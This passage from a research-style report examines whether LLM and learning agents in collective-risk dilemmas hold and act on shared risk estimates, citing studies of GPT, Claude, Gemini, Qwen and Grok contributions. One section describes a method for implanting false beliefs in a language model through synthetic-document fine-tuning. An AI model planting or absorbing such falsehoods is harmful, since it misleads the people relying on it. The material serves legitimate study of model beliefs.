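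An algorithm may be able to learn the right charge when nobody can specify it. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) tries this in a simulated orchard, where two agents pick apples that grow back faster when more are left. The researchers recorded 500 episodes in which the agents acted at random and some of the apples suddenly disappeared. They ranked the episodes by how well the pair coped and inferred a reward function that scored the better episodes higher. They then trained new agents on a combination of this shared reward and each agent's own harvest.

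No apples can grow back once the last one is picked. The new agents picked the last apple in only 13.2% of test episodes, and they harvested more than agents trained in standard ways. In a larger orchard with four agents, they picked it in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents given an ordinary reward for picking apples.

The best version relied on features of the orchard that the researchers had chosen by hand, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple. The method also needs a full view of the orchard and the exact time of the disruption. Some versions made the agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate very few. None of the agents acquired an estimate of the danger. They had learned to value situations in which apples last, so a new figure for the danger would have no effect on them.

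### Broadcasting a figure

Announcing the risk takes less effort than any of these methods, but a learner with just two scores can't use it. One solution is to show the agent a risk figure at the start of every game and have it keep separate scores for each level of risk. In training, the figure would vary from game to game, and disasters would occur at the stated rate. With ten levels, the agent needs roughly ten times as much experience, and the problem of rare disasters returns at the low levels unless the designer simulates extra ones. An agent trained this way also learns that the figure is always right, so a false figure could easily mislead it later.

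*Quantifying Harm* reports that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. Broadcasting an estimate could therefore leave a mixed group divided, even if everyone accepted the figure. Language models can be given the estimate in the prompt, but Huynh and colleagues found that models that ranked their options correctly at each stated risk often barely changed their play.

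### Checking that an agent holds the estimate

An inspector with access to a model-based agent can read its risk parameter. The inspector should also change the parameter and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, since the planner may make little use of that number.

Without such access, the inspector has to infer the estimate from the agent's choices. In the standard game, the inspector could have the agent contribute last and vary how much the group still needs. A risk-neutral agent will contribute up to 40 times its estimate, so one that contributes 24 units but refuses to contribute 26 has an estimate between 0.60 and 0.65. A cautious agent may contribute as much as a less cautious one with a higher estimate, so the inspector should first measure the agent's risk attitude by offering it gambles with known odds. This test wouldn't work on Merhej's agents, because they don't observe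 how much the group still needs.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how deeply a language model believes something. They introduced 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second directly edited the parts of the network associated with the fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the fact were true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

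The researchers then tested whether the model used the fact in loosely related tasks, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. For instance, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. To challenge the model, they told it that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

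Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often abandoned them when challenged, and the falsehood could be detected from their internal activity. Direct editing did poorly on every kind of test. Training on documents usually produced beliefs that passed all three kinds, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

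An estimate given only in a prompt may not survive a discussion with agents that hold a different one. Training on documents should be more durable, but the method instilled plausible falsehoods about as well as one would hope it instils truths, so passing the tests is no evidence that an estimate is correct. The facts it was used to teach were also statements that a model could accept or reject, and distinguishing an estimate of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes finer questions, such as how many of 1,000 groups that missed their targets would lose their savings, or what a fair insurance premium would be. Outsiders can ask these questions of any model they can talk to, but they need access to its weights to examine its internal activity.

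### Keeping it in place

An agent that passes every test may still change when its developer trains it further. Merhej's learners lose almost all trace of their old experience within 5,000 games. If a developer rewards a language model for its own earnings, training will tend to favour smaller contributions, because the group member who contributes least earns most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection by payoff within a single group, the model that contributed least came out ahead. A language model's change could be less visible than that of Merhej's learners, because it could still answer "0.6" while no longer acting on that estimate.

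Developers can slow this drift by mixing old examples of disaster into all later training, as Lipton and colleagues do with their permanent store, and by repeating the tests after every update. They can also freeze the estimate, but the agents will keep making sacrifices to avoid the danger even if it disappears.

The agents could instead all update at the same time and from the same data, so that their estimates change together. A single developer can do this with copies of one model. Competing developers would have to share data and coordinate their training schedules, and a developer whose agent would earn more by contributing less has a reason to refuse.

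## Whether language-model agents act on the risk they are told

A risk estimate that persists through training helps a group only if the agents act on it. This is fairly easy to check in language models because a designer can state the risk in the prompt and see whether contributions change with it. In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models this way in 3,950 games, with stated risks from 0 to 1.

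Every player in a game read the same figure, so the agents started with what the proposal is meant to achieve. (No prompt told a player that the others had read the figure too, so this was a shared estimate without explicit common knowledge.)

### Six copies and one stated risk

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the main set of games, six copies of one model played the standard game, ten times at each of eleven risk levels. Every round, each copy received a fresh prompt with the rules, the risk and everyone's past contributions. The prompt didn't show the running total, so a player could get it only by adding up past contributions.

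The table gives the average amount each player paid out of 40 units.

| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | Games that reached the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
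| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |

All the models except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk. Their average payments above and below a risk of one half differed by at most 0.2 units. By contrast, human groups in Milinski's original experiment did much better at high risk than at low risk.

All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero. Such a payment costs the player money and protects nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can justify it. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 units at a risk of 0.1, so its payments depended on whether there was any risk but not on how large the risk was.

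Contributing by habit cost the players money. Gemini's players gave a fixed share, which is ideal when the risk is above one half but at a risk of 0.1 gives up nearly half of what the group could have kept. Qwen's players gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then almost always nothing in the tenth, so their groups missed the target in 108 of 110 games. All 108 would have reached it if all six players had repeated their previous move. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target by about the seventh round, after which each player gave another 13 units on average for no benefit.

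Across all its games with the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna skipped the last payment only 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when the usual payments from the others would have been enough. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one player, but the group fails if all six copies do it. Its groups reached the target in 92% of games when they entered the last round exactly on schedule, but in only 27% when they entered it ahead of schedule. The copies agreed about the risk and were probably reasoning alike, which led too many of them to skip the last payment at once.

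### Correct answers, unchanged play

To check whether the models had taken in the risk, Huynh and colleagues repeated 150 games and questioned one player in each, in separate calls that had no effect on play. All five models gave the correct probability of disaster every time.

A harder question was which plan would earn more on average, paying 2 units every round and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. All three changed their answers as the risk changed. When the risk was 0.1, 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds favoured paying nothing. Yet the players that gave these answers paid an average of 20.1 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.3 at 0.9.

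All 90 of Qwen's answers favoured paying nothing, even at a risk of 0.9, where that answer is wrong, yet it kept paying 18 units. Grok's answers were right 46% of the time.

A correct answer here doesn't prove that a model had identified its best move, because the question gave both outcomes and left out how the other players might react. A very cautious player could also rank the averages correctly and still prefer a guaranteed 20 units. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify an agent's estimate by asking for it, because the models reported the risk perfectly and their reports were almost useless for predicting what they would pay.

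### Telling agents what they are playing for

The standard prompt does not state the player's goal. It calls the pool a "climate account" and tells players that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues first replaced this language with neutral wording, and most models' average payments changed little. They then added an opening paragraph telling each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. With that paragraph, the average payments were as follows.

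| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini now paid nothing at zero risk but still paid a full share at a risk of 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Its groups missed the target in all ten games at 0.1, yet each player could expect about 29 units, up from about 20 under the standard prompt. Paying nothing would have raised this to 36.

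Aligning agents' risk estimates can change how much a group collects only if its members respond to those estimates. Suppose three copies of GPT-5.6 Luna read a risk of 0.1 and three read 0.9, and each contributes as much as it did in these games. With the goal stated, the group collects about 83 units and fails. If all six read 0.9, it collects about 121 and succeeds. Under the standard prompt, the group collects about 120 whichever figures its members read, so aligning their estimates would not raise the total.

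That calculation ignores how the players would react to each other over ten rounds, so it cannot replace an experiment. None of the experiments in this section gives language-model agents different risk estimates and then brings the estimates together. A good first experiment would use the stated-goal prompt, because it is the only condition here in which a model clearly responded to the size of the risk.

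### Why the models pay anyway

Strong risk aversion could account for part of the pattern. A sufficiently risk-averse player will pay an equal share at any risk above zero, to avoid any chance of ending up with nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna plays this way under the standard prompt, as do Claude and Gemini once they have a stated goal. Risk aversion can't explain payments at zero risk. It also poorly explains why the added paragraph cut GPT-5.6 Luna's payment at a risk of 0.1 from 20 units to 7.7, since that paragraph gave no instruction about how to weigh gambles.

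Another possibility is that the models split the target equally because it is the obvious thing to do. The standard prompt hints at an equal split by mentioning an average of 2 units per player per round and using that payment as an example. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both hints, no model paid significantly less. Gemini still paid exactly 2 units nearly every time, an amount it could work out by dividing the target. Qwen's average rose from about 18 units to 35, and Grok's rose to the full 40, so the hints seem to have lowered these two models' payments. Deleting the hints changed Qwen's payments by 16 units, whereas raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 had not changed them at all.

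The habit may also come from later training, if developers taught their models to do their share unless told otherwise. That would fit the sharp drop in payments at zero risk once the prompt stated a selfish goal. Or perhaps models calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default when asked for a move. Huynh and colleagues offer these accounts as hypotheses, since they recorded the models' choices but not their reasoning.

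The researchers ran only ten games per condition, all in English, and phrased the goal in only one way. They never told players to maximise the group's payoff, so we can't tell whether the difference came from having a clear goal or from that goal being selfish. The models were either small or run without step-by-step reasoning, as a company might choose in order to run many agents cheaply, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers also prompted the models for only the decision, which may have discouraged calculation. A stronger model might well play in line with its answers. That wouldn't necessarily help the group, because a model that calculates better may also free-ride better. Huynh and colleagues note that reasoning models have done so in other public-goods games.

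Models can respond strongly to instructions about risk attitude, at least in a different task. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B a cautious, neutral or bold persona. Each agent repeatedly chose one of nine locations, where higher numbers meant larger rewards but a greater chance of a predator attack. The agents had to learn that chance from experience. When they played alone, the cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average, the neutral ones 4.5 and the bold ones 7.2. Predators caught the bold agents in 58% of these trials and the cautious ones in 15%, so agents with different attitudes also gathered different evidence about the danger.

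The agents then played in pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its members' two choices and shared the results equally, which left no room for free-riding. Partners moved towards each other, as people do in the same task, but unlike people they showed no detectable response to each other's latest move. Agents can evidently come to act more alike without responding much to each other, and similar behaviour does not prove that they agree about the danger. A shared estimate would not be enough to make them act alike either, because some agents could still be far bolder than others if a designer gave them all the same figure but let users write their personas.

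### Partners that follow a script

In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five simple programs, without telling the model what they were. In some games the programs never contributed, so the group couldn't reach the target. In others they always contributed 4 units, so the group would reach it without the model's help. In both cases the model does best by contributing nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games of these two kinds.

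Some early payments are reasonable, because a player needs time to learn what its partners are like. After about six rounds, however, a player could tell from the record that no further payment could affect the outcome. The table shows average payments before and after that point.

| Model | Before, partners never pay | Before, partners always pay 4 | After, partners never pay | After, partners always pay 4 |
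|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped paying once further payments were pointless, while Qwen and Grok kept paying. Errors in adding up the pool may explain some of the waste, but the first three models' play shows that the total could be worked out from the prompt.

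The four models other than Grok adjusted to their partners, though not always sensibly. They took some account of whether they were needed but hardly any of the risk. The type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what they paid across the games with fixed payments. The risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, accounted for at most 5%, compared with half for a player that always chose the best response.

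The clearest case is a group in which the five programs each contribute 2 units every round. The model then does best by contributing nothing if the risk is below one half and a total of 20 units if it is above. But no model's average contribution differed by more than 2 units between low and high risks.

### One missing payment

Agents from different developers will often have to interact, and Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games with two models in each group. Five copies of Gemini contribute exactly 20 units each, so if the sixth player is a copy of Qwen that skips its last contribution, the group ends with 118 units, 2 short of the target. These groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never missed it. Five copies of Claude with one copy of Qwen succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude tends to contribute slightly more than an equal share, which leaves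 a margin.

Of the 385 mixed groups that failed, 323 included Qwen. If every Qwen agent that contributed 0 in the last round had contributed 2 instead, and nothing else had changed, 298 of those groups would have succeeded. The stated risk made little difference to these results. Groups of Gemini and Qwen reached the target in 8% of games at a stated risk of 0.1 and in 10% at 0.9.

Contributing extra protects the group against a single lapse, but it also lets others contribute less. When playing alongside five copies of Grok, which contribute far more than they need to, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Claude and Gemini mostly cut back after the pool was full, which did no harm, but GPT-5.6 Luna mostly cut back while the group was still short.

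People who program agents in advance also have trouble hitting a target precisely, but delegating may help groups reach it. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) ran the standard game at a risk of 0.9 in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded, compared with 13 of 15 when they chose a ready-made program and 7 of 8 when they adjusted a program's rules themselves. One explanation is that delegation commits people to a plan, so they can't give up when others contribute little in the early rounds. But the samples are small, and even if delegation had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would arise about one time in five.

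The larger experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, with 460 participants, was less encouraging. Participants who delegated contributed in more rounds than those who played for themselves. When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4 units, delegating groups collected an average of 92 units in their first game, above the target of 80, but they did not succeed significantly more often than groups that played for themselves. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of groups that played for themselves succeeded, and delegating groups did significantly worse.

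Totals varied more among groups that delegated, so some could fall short even when the average was high. A person who sees that the group is 1 unit short can contribute that unit, but a program does so only if its owner anticipated that situation. Everyone in the experiment had been told the same risk, so agreeing on it did not help with this problem.

### Which agents others copy

Qwen's skipped payment ruined many groups, but within those groups it came out ahead. Huynh and colleagues prove that this has to happen. Two players in the same group face the same pool and the same lottery, so their expected payoffs can differ only because of what each held back. If player *i* paid *xᵢ* and player *j* paid *xⱼ*, then

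expected payoff of *i* − expected payoff of *j* = *c* × (*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*),

where *c* is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − *p* if it didn't. As long as *p* is below 1, whoever pays less earns more on average, even if that player caused the failure. At a risk of 0.9, a single copy of Qwen among five copies of Gemini earned 9.5 units on average and its partners earned 9.2. In a group made up only of Gemini, every player kept 20.

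This matters whenever people keep or copy the agents that earn most. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which an agent compares its average earnings with another's and is more likely to switch to the other's model if that model earns more. Occasionally a new model enters and either takes over or dies out. A population of six agents always plays as one group, while agents in a population of thirty form new groups of six at random.

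| Risk | Most common model among six agents | Success rate | Most common model among thirty agents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen3-235B (89%) | 9% | Qwen3-235B (100%) | 0% |
| 0.5 | Qwen3-235B (66%) | 28% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |
| 0.9 | Qwen3-235B (47%) | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |

The percentages in brackets are long-run shares of the population. Picking one of the five models at random would give a success rate of about 75% at each risk. In the population of six, other agents compare Qwen only with agents whose results it has lowered. In a larger population, some Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and do very well, and other agents copy them. Seven agents are enough for this at a risk of 0.9, and eight at 0.5.

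These results depend on which models are available. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna takes over the larger population at moderate and high risks, and about a quarter of its groups miss the target. A larger population also changes who plays with whom, so the simulation doesn't show that comparing earnings more widely would be enough by itself.

Still, it suggests when a high risk estimate could last. Suppose a developer has produced agents whose payments rise with their estimates. Agents that earn more are copied more, and their earnings depend on the true risk, whatever they believe. In one isolated group, an agent with a slightly lower estimate, or one that ignores its estimate, will tend to earn more than its partners and spread. In a larger mixed population, a high estimate is more likely to last if the danger is real, because groups that miss the target lose so much. It lacks that protection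 if the danger is small, so a deliberately exaggerated estimate would be harder to sustain than an accurate one. Anyone choosing which agents to keep should therefore look at how they do across many groups.

A large population doesn't sustain cooperation if the groups are also large. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for several games and then turn them into code. They told the models to favour the group in half the prompts and themselves in the other half. In their version of the collective-risk game, contributing costs 1 unit a round, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. A group that falls short always loses this benefit, so agents have no probability of loss to disagree about.

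The instructions had a large effect. Across all the histories Willis and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 Mini's group-minded strategies contributed 91% of the time and its selfish ones 24%, and the other two models showed gaps almost as wide. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more, and scored the results from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

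| Group size | Users with group-minded agents at the end | Score | Score if nobody ever contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The last column follows from the rules of the game. Groups of 64 ended up about as badly off as if no agent had ever contributed, even though the loss was certain and every model was told so in the rules. In a group that size, one agent's contribution rarely decides the outcome, so knowing how bad failure would be gives it little reason to contribute.

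## What agreement about risk leaves unsolved

Even if designers achieve everything they aim for, and six agents share an accurate estimate of the risk, know that the others share it, and all act on it, the agents can still miss the target. Better information about the risk would not remove the causes of this failure.

### Free-riding

Huynh and colleagues showed that in the standard game, an agent has no reason to contribute more than its 40 units multiplied by the risk. At a shared estimate of 0.5 that limit is 20, so the group reaches its target only if every agent contributes an equal share. At 0.7 the limit is 28, and five agents can cover the whole target by contributing 24 each. If one agent convincingly refuses to contribute, the other five can cover its share and keep 16 units each, or contribute nothing and expect to keep 12. They do better by covering its share, and the agent that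 refused keeps all 40 of its units.

If two agents try this, the remaining four would have to pay 30 each, which is more than they are willing to pay. The group then misses the target, and each agent's expected payoff is 12. Agreeing on a higher risk therefore makes the target easier to reach, but it also gives each agent more opportunity to contribute nothing and let the others pay.

### Unequal exposure

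Unlike a free-rider, which could lose its savings in a disaster, an agent that the disaster can't harm has no selfish reason to help prevent it, however well it understands the danger to others.

In one version of the game, each agent pays either 20 units or nothing, and three must pay to prevent the disaster. All six agents know that the risk is 0.9, but only two of them would lose their savings in a disaster. Those two would pay if a third agent did, because each would keep 20 units instead of an expected 4. But the third payment has to come from an agent whose savings are safe, and paying would only leave that agent 20 units poorer. So nobody pays, and the group expects to keep 168 units instead of the 180 it would have kept if three had paid.

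Cooperation among people can break down in the same way. In laboratory games where the poorer members of a group face the greater risk, the richer members give a smaller share of their money, and groups fail. But in simulations from *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, agents that faced unequal risks contributed more when their wealth was also unequal. The effect of unequal wealth probably depends largely on whether the richer agents also face the greater risk.

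### Different attitudes to the same 0.4

Suppose the shared estimate of the risk is 0.4 and the last agent can save the group by contributing 20 units. The formula for risk attitude introduced earlier implies that a cautious agent with *a* = 0.5 contributes, while a risk-neutral one refuses.

The difference also affects whether a group can reach the target of 120 units. If contributions must be even numbers, the cautious agent will contribute up to 24 units in the standard game, the risk-neutral agent up to 16, and a bold agent with *a* = −1 only up to 8. Three cautious agents and three neutral ones can just reach 120. If a bold agent replaces one of the neutral ones, the group will contribute at most 112.

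It isn't obvious that anyone should change the bold agent's attitude. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that most people show some aversion to risk, but leaves open whether agents acting for them should share it. The report contrasts seeing such an agent as a proxy for its user, which suggests copying the user's attitude, with seeing it as an off-the-shelf tool, which can come with an attitude the developer has chosen. Copying users' attitudes would bring all the variety of human attitudes into a group of agents. Letting developers choose would reduce that variety, at least among agents from one developer, but some users would then have agents that take risks they dislike. A reckless agent can also expose its developer to legal liability and damage the developer's reputation.

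### Not knowing where the target is

So far the agents have known exactly how much they need to collect. Real thresholds are seldom that clear, and uncertainty about them can ruin cooperation even when all the agents share that uncertainty.

Suppose all six agents know that the risk is 0.9 and that the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 140. The group does best by collecting 140, which leaves each agent with 16.7 units for certain. But an agent that pays 10 units less than its share adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of missing the target. It then has 26.7 units and a 22.5% chance of losing them, so it expects to keep 20.7 on average. The other agents have the same incentive to pay less. If they can pay any amount and all respond alike, they settle on paying about 19 units each, or 116 in total. They then have a 60% chance of missing the target and expect to keep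 fewer than 10 units each.

Holding back one unit saves that unit and raises the chance of a miss by 1 divided by the width of the range. Paying in full is therefore stable only if

width of the range ≤ risk × what the agent has left after paying.

At a risk of 0.9 this allows a range of about 17 units, for example from 112 to 128.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a condition of this kind for their game and tested it on 500 students in groups of ten. The target averaged 150 chips in every treatment. Their theory predicted that cooperation would be possible if the range of possible targets was narrower than 15.8 chips and would otherwise collapse.

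| Target | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. With a range twice as wide, no group escaped. People rarely follow a theoretical dividing line so closely, although they still paid something on the wrong side of it, where the theory predicts they would pay nothing.

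Talking didn't prevent these groups from failing. In their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players facing a target between 100 and 200 proposed a higher group total than players with a known target (an average of 166 chips, compared with 152), but then contributed about half as much. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to get others to contribute.

Agreement about the odds may still be useful. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the target, and uncertainty was most harmful when players didn't know how likely each possible target was. People also seem to cooperate more when there is an uncertain threshold to avoid than when there is none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. But a shared estimate of the target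 also has to be narrow, and that may not be possible.

### Who pays how much

When the agents are alike, an equal split is the obvious choice. Once they differ, several splits can look fair.

Suppose the risk is again 0.9 in the standard game, with a target of 120 units, but a disaster would take all the savings of three agents and only a third of the savings of the other three. Missing the target would cause an expected loss of 36 units for each of the first three and 12 for each of the others, and no agent will pay more than its expected loss. The safer agents would therefore reject an equal split of 20 each. They could accept paying 10 each while the more exposed agents pay 30, or paying 5 each while the more exposed agents pay 35.

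| Rule | More exposed agents pay | Safer agents pay | Gain over letting the group fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected loss | 30 | 10 | 6 and 2 |
| Equal gains for everyone | 32 | 8 | 4 and 4 |

Both splits reach the target and give no agent a reason to back out. The group keeps 120 units under either, so instructing the agents to maximise the group's total doesn't settle which split to use. If the exposed agents follow the first split and the safer agents follow the second, they contribute 114 units in total and miss the target, even though each agent has contributed what it considers fair.

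In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call normative disagreement, which arises when developers separately train their agents to maximise different welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes for the group, for example by the sum of the payoffs or by the smallest one. They trained pairs of learning agents and then matched agents from different training runs. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, the new pairs usually cooperated. In games with several good outcomes that favoured different players, performance fell slightly when both agents had learned the same welfare function and sharply when they had learned different ones. The agents shared a correct model of their situation and knew each other's rewards, so these failures occurred under better agreement about the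 facts than any method of aligning risk estimates could realistically produce.

One remedy is to make agents more flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different function, it drew another from its set, and it punished the partner only for real defection. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no function in common. But a stubborn partner gets its way. In the example above, safer agents that accept only equal gains will pay 8 each if the exposed agents are open to both rules, so every developer has some reason to build stubborn agents.

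People may compromise by correcting inequalities as they go. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, successful groups tended to even out what their members had left, and the richer players showed early on that they were willing to pay more.

### Changing the payoffs

All these obstacles concern what agents stand to gain or lose, so it makes sense to work on that directly.

The simplest tool is a side payment, which *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) describes as money that compensates an agent for accepting a deal that would otherwise leave it worse off. These payments add up to zero across the group. In the example with two exposed agents and four safe ones, each exposed agent could give 11 units to a safe agent that agrees to be the third contributor. The safe agent then ends with 42 units instead of 40, and the exposed agents keep 9 each instead of an expected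 4. The safe agent might take the money without contributing, but this is easy to prevent if everyone can see who contributed and the payment comes afterwards.

Fines can deal with an uncertain target without reducing the uncertainty. When the target lies somewhere between 100 and 140 and the risk is 0.9, a fine of about 0.63 units for every unit an agent holds back is enough to make full contribution stable. Whoever collects the fine needs to know only how much each agent contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that restricted trade with countries outside it. A country will want to join if it would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain from free-riding, provided it expects others to join.

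Designers can also build agents that care about the group. Suppose an agent values each unit of another agent's savings at some fraction, or weight, of a unit of its own. The weight needed to make it pay depends heavily on its exposure, and is much smaller for an agent that shares the danger than for a safe one. In the game with three payers, a risk of 0.4 and all six agents exposed, a risk-neutral agent whose payment is decisive gives up 4 units of its own expected savings by paying and adds 64 to the others', so a weight of 1/16 is enough. In the example with two exposed agents, the safe agent gives up 20 units to add 36, so it needs a weight of more than 0.55.

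The amount that safer agents should contribute also depends on the size of the gap, δ. Merhej and colleagues compared what low-risk agents would contribute if each class of agents pursued its own interest with what they would contribute if everyone maximised the population's total welfare. At an average risk of 0.5, low-risk agents would contribute less under welfare maximisation than under self-interest while the gap was small, but more once δ passed 0.2.

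### Mediators

A mediator is a party outside the game that changes the rules, the payoffs or the players' information so that self-interested choices lead to a better result. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for using mediators earlier than usual, when people choose which agents to deploy. But their methods also work inside a collective-risk dilemma.

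A mediator can help agents settle who pays by recommending actions. Suppose six identical agents have 40 units each, three of them must pay 20 units each to prevent a catastrophe, and all know that the risk is 0.8 if they fail. If every agent pays with the same probability, independently of the others, the only equilibrium is for all of them to refuse, which leaves each with an expected 8 units. A mediator can instead pick three agents at random and ask them to pay. Each of the three then has reason to obey, because the group would fail without their payment. Before the draw, every agent has an even chance of keeping 20 or 40 units. The mediator achieves this without telling the agents anything about the danger or forcing anyone to pay.

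Another method is for a mediator to promise compensation to any agent that pays alone. In the two-agent game at a risk of 0.6, an agent may refuse to pay because the other might not pay. A lone payer's expected payoff is 8 units, and a refuser's is 16. If the mediator guarantees a lone payer 9 extra units, whether or not disaster strikes, paying becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents then pay, so the guarantee costs the mediator nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz give a similar example with two companies choosing a message format for their agents. The mediator must still have the money and keep it where the disaster can't destroy it.

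Mediation has also been applied to existing data on 13 language models bargaining in pairs. In the calculated equilibria, restricting both sides to a selection of Google's models raised the combined payoff by 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for users who followed the recommendation, raised it by 30%. Neither scheme was tried on real users. The 11% gain depended on leaving out one Google model, because including it created a second equilibrium worse than having no mediator. A mediator therefore needs to know the payoffs well, and groups whose members are not governed by a common platform may have no one to act as mediator.

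### Contracts that put disagreement to use

Contingent contracts can work because agents disagree about the risk, whereas the remedies above work when agents agree. The terms of such a contract depend on something the parties can check later. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier who will share a profit of 9, 12 or 15 million dollars, depending on which parts turn out to be available. The supplier dislikes risk and the laptop maker doesn't mind it. One efficient contract pays the supplier 4 million in every case and lets the laptop maker's share vary from 5 to 11 million.

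That contract depends on the agents having different attitudes toward risk. Agents can also make a deal when their estimates differ, because one that thinks disaster is unlikely can promise a large payment if it happens and still expect to pay little.

Suppose two agents with 40 units each need 40 in total, and can split the cost however they like. One puts the risk at 0.7 and will pay up to 28. The other puts it at 0.2 and will pay up to 8. They are 4 units short, and averaging their estimates would leave them just as short. But another pair of agents, facing the same risk, has already missed its target and will soon find out whether disaster follows. The two agents sign this contract:

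- The worried agent pays 32 units towards the target and the unworried agent pays 8.
- If disaster strikes the other pair, the unworried agent gives the worried one 16 units.
- If it doesn't, the worried agent gives the unworried one 5 units.

By its own estimate, the worried agent gains 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 5 = 9.7 units from the two promises. It expects to end up with 17.7, compared with 12 if nobody pays. The unworried agent gains 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.8 and expects 32.8 instead of 32. Both sign and reach the target without either changing its mind about the danger.

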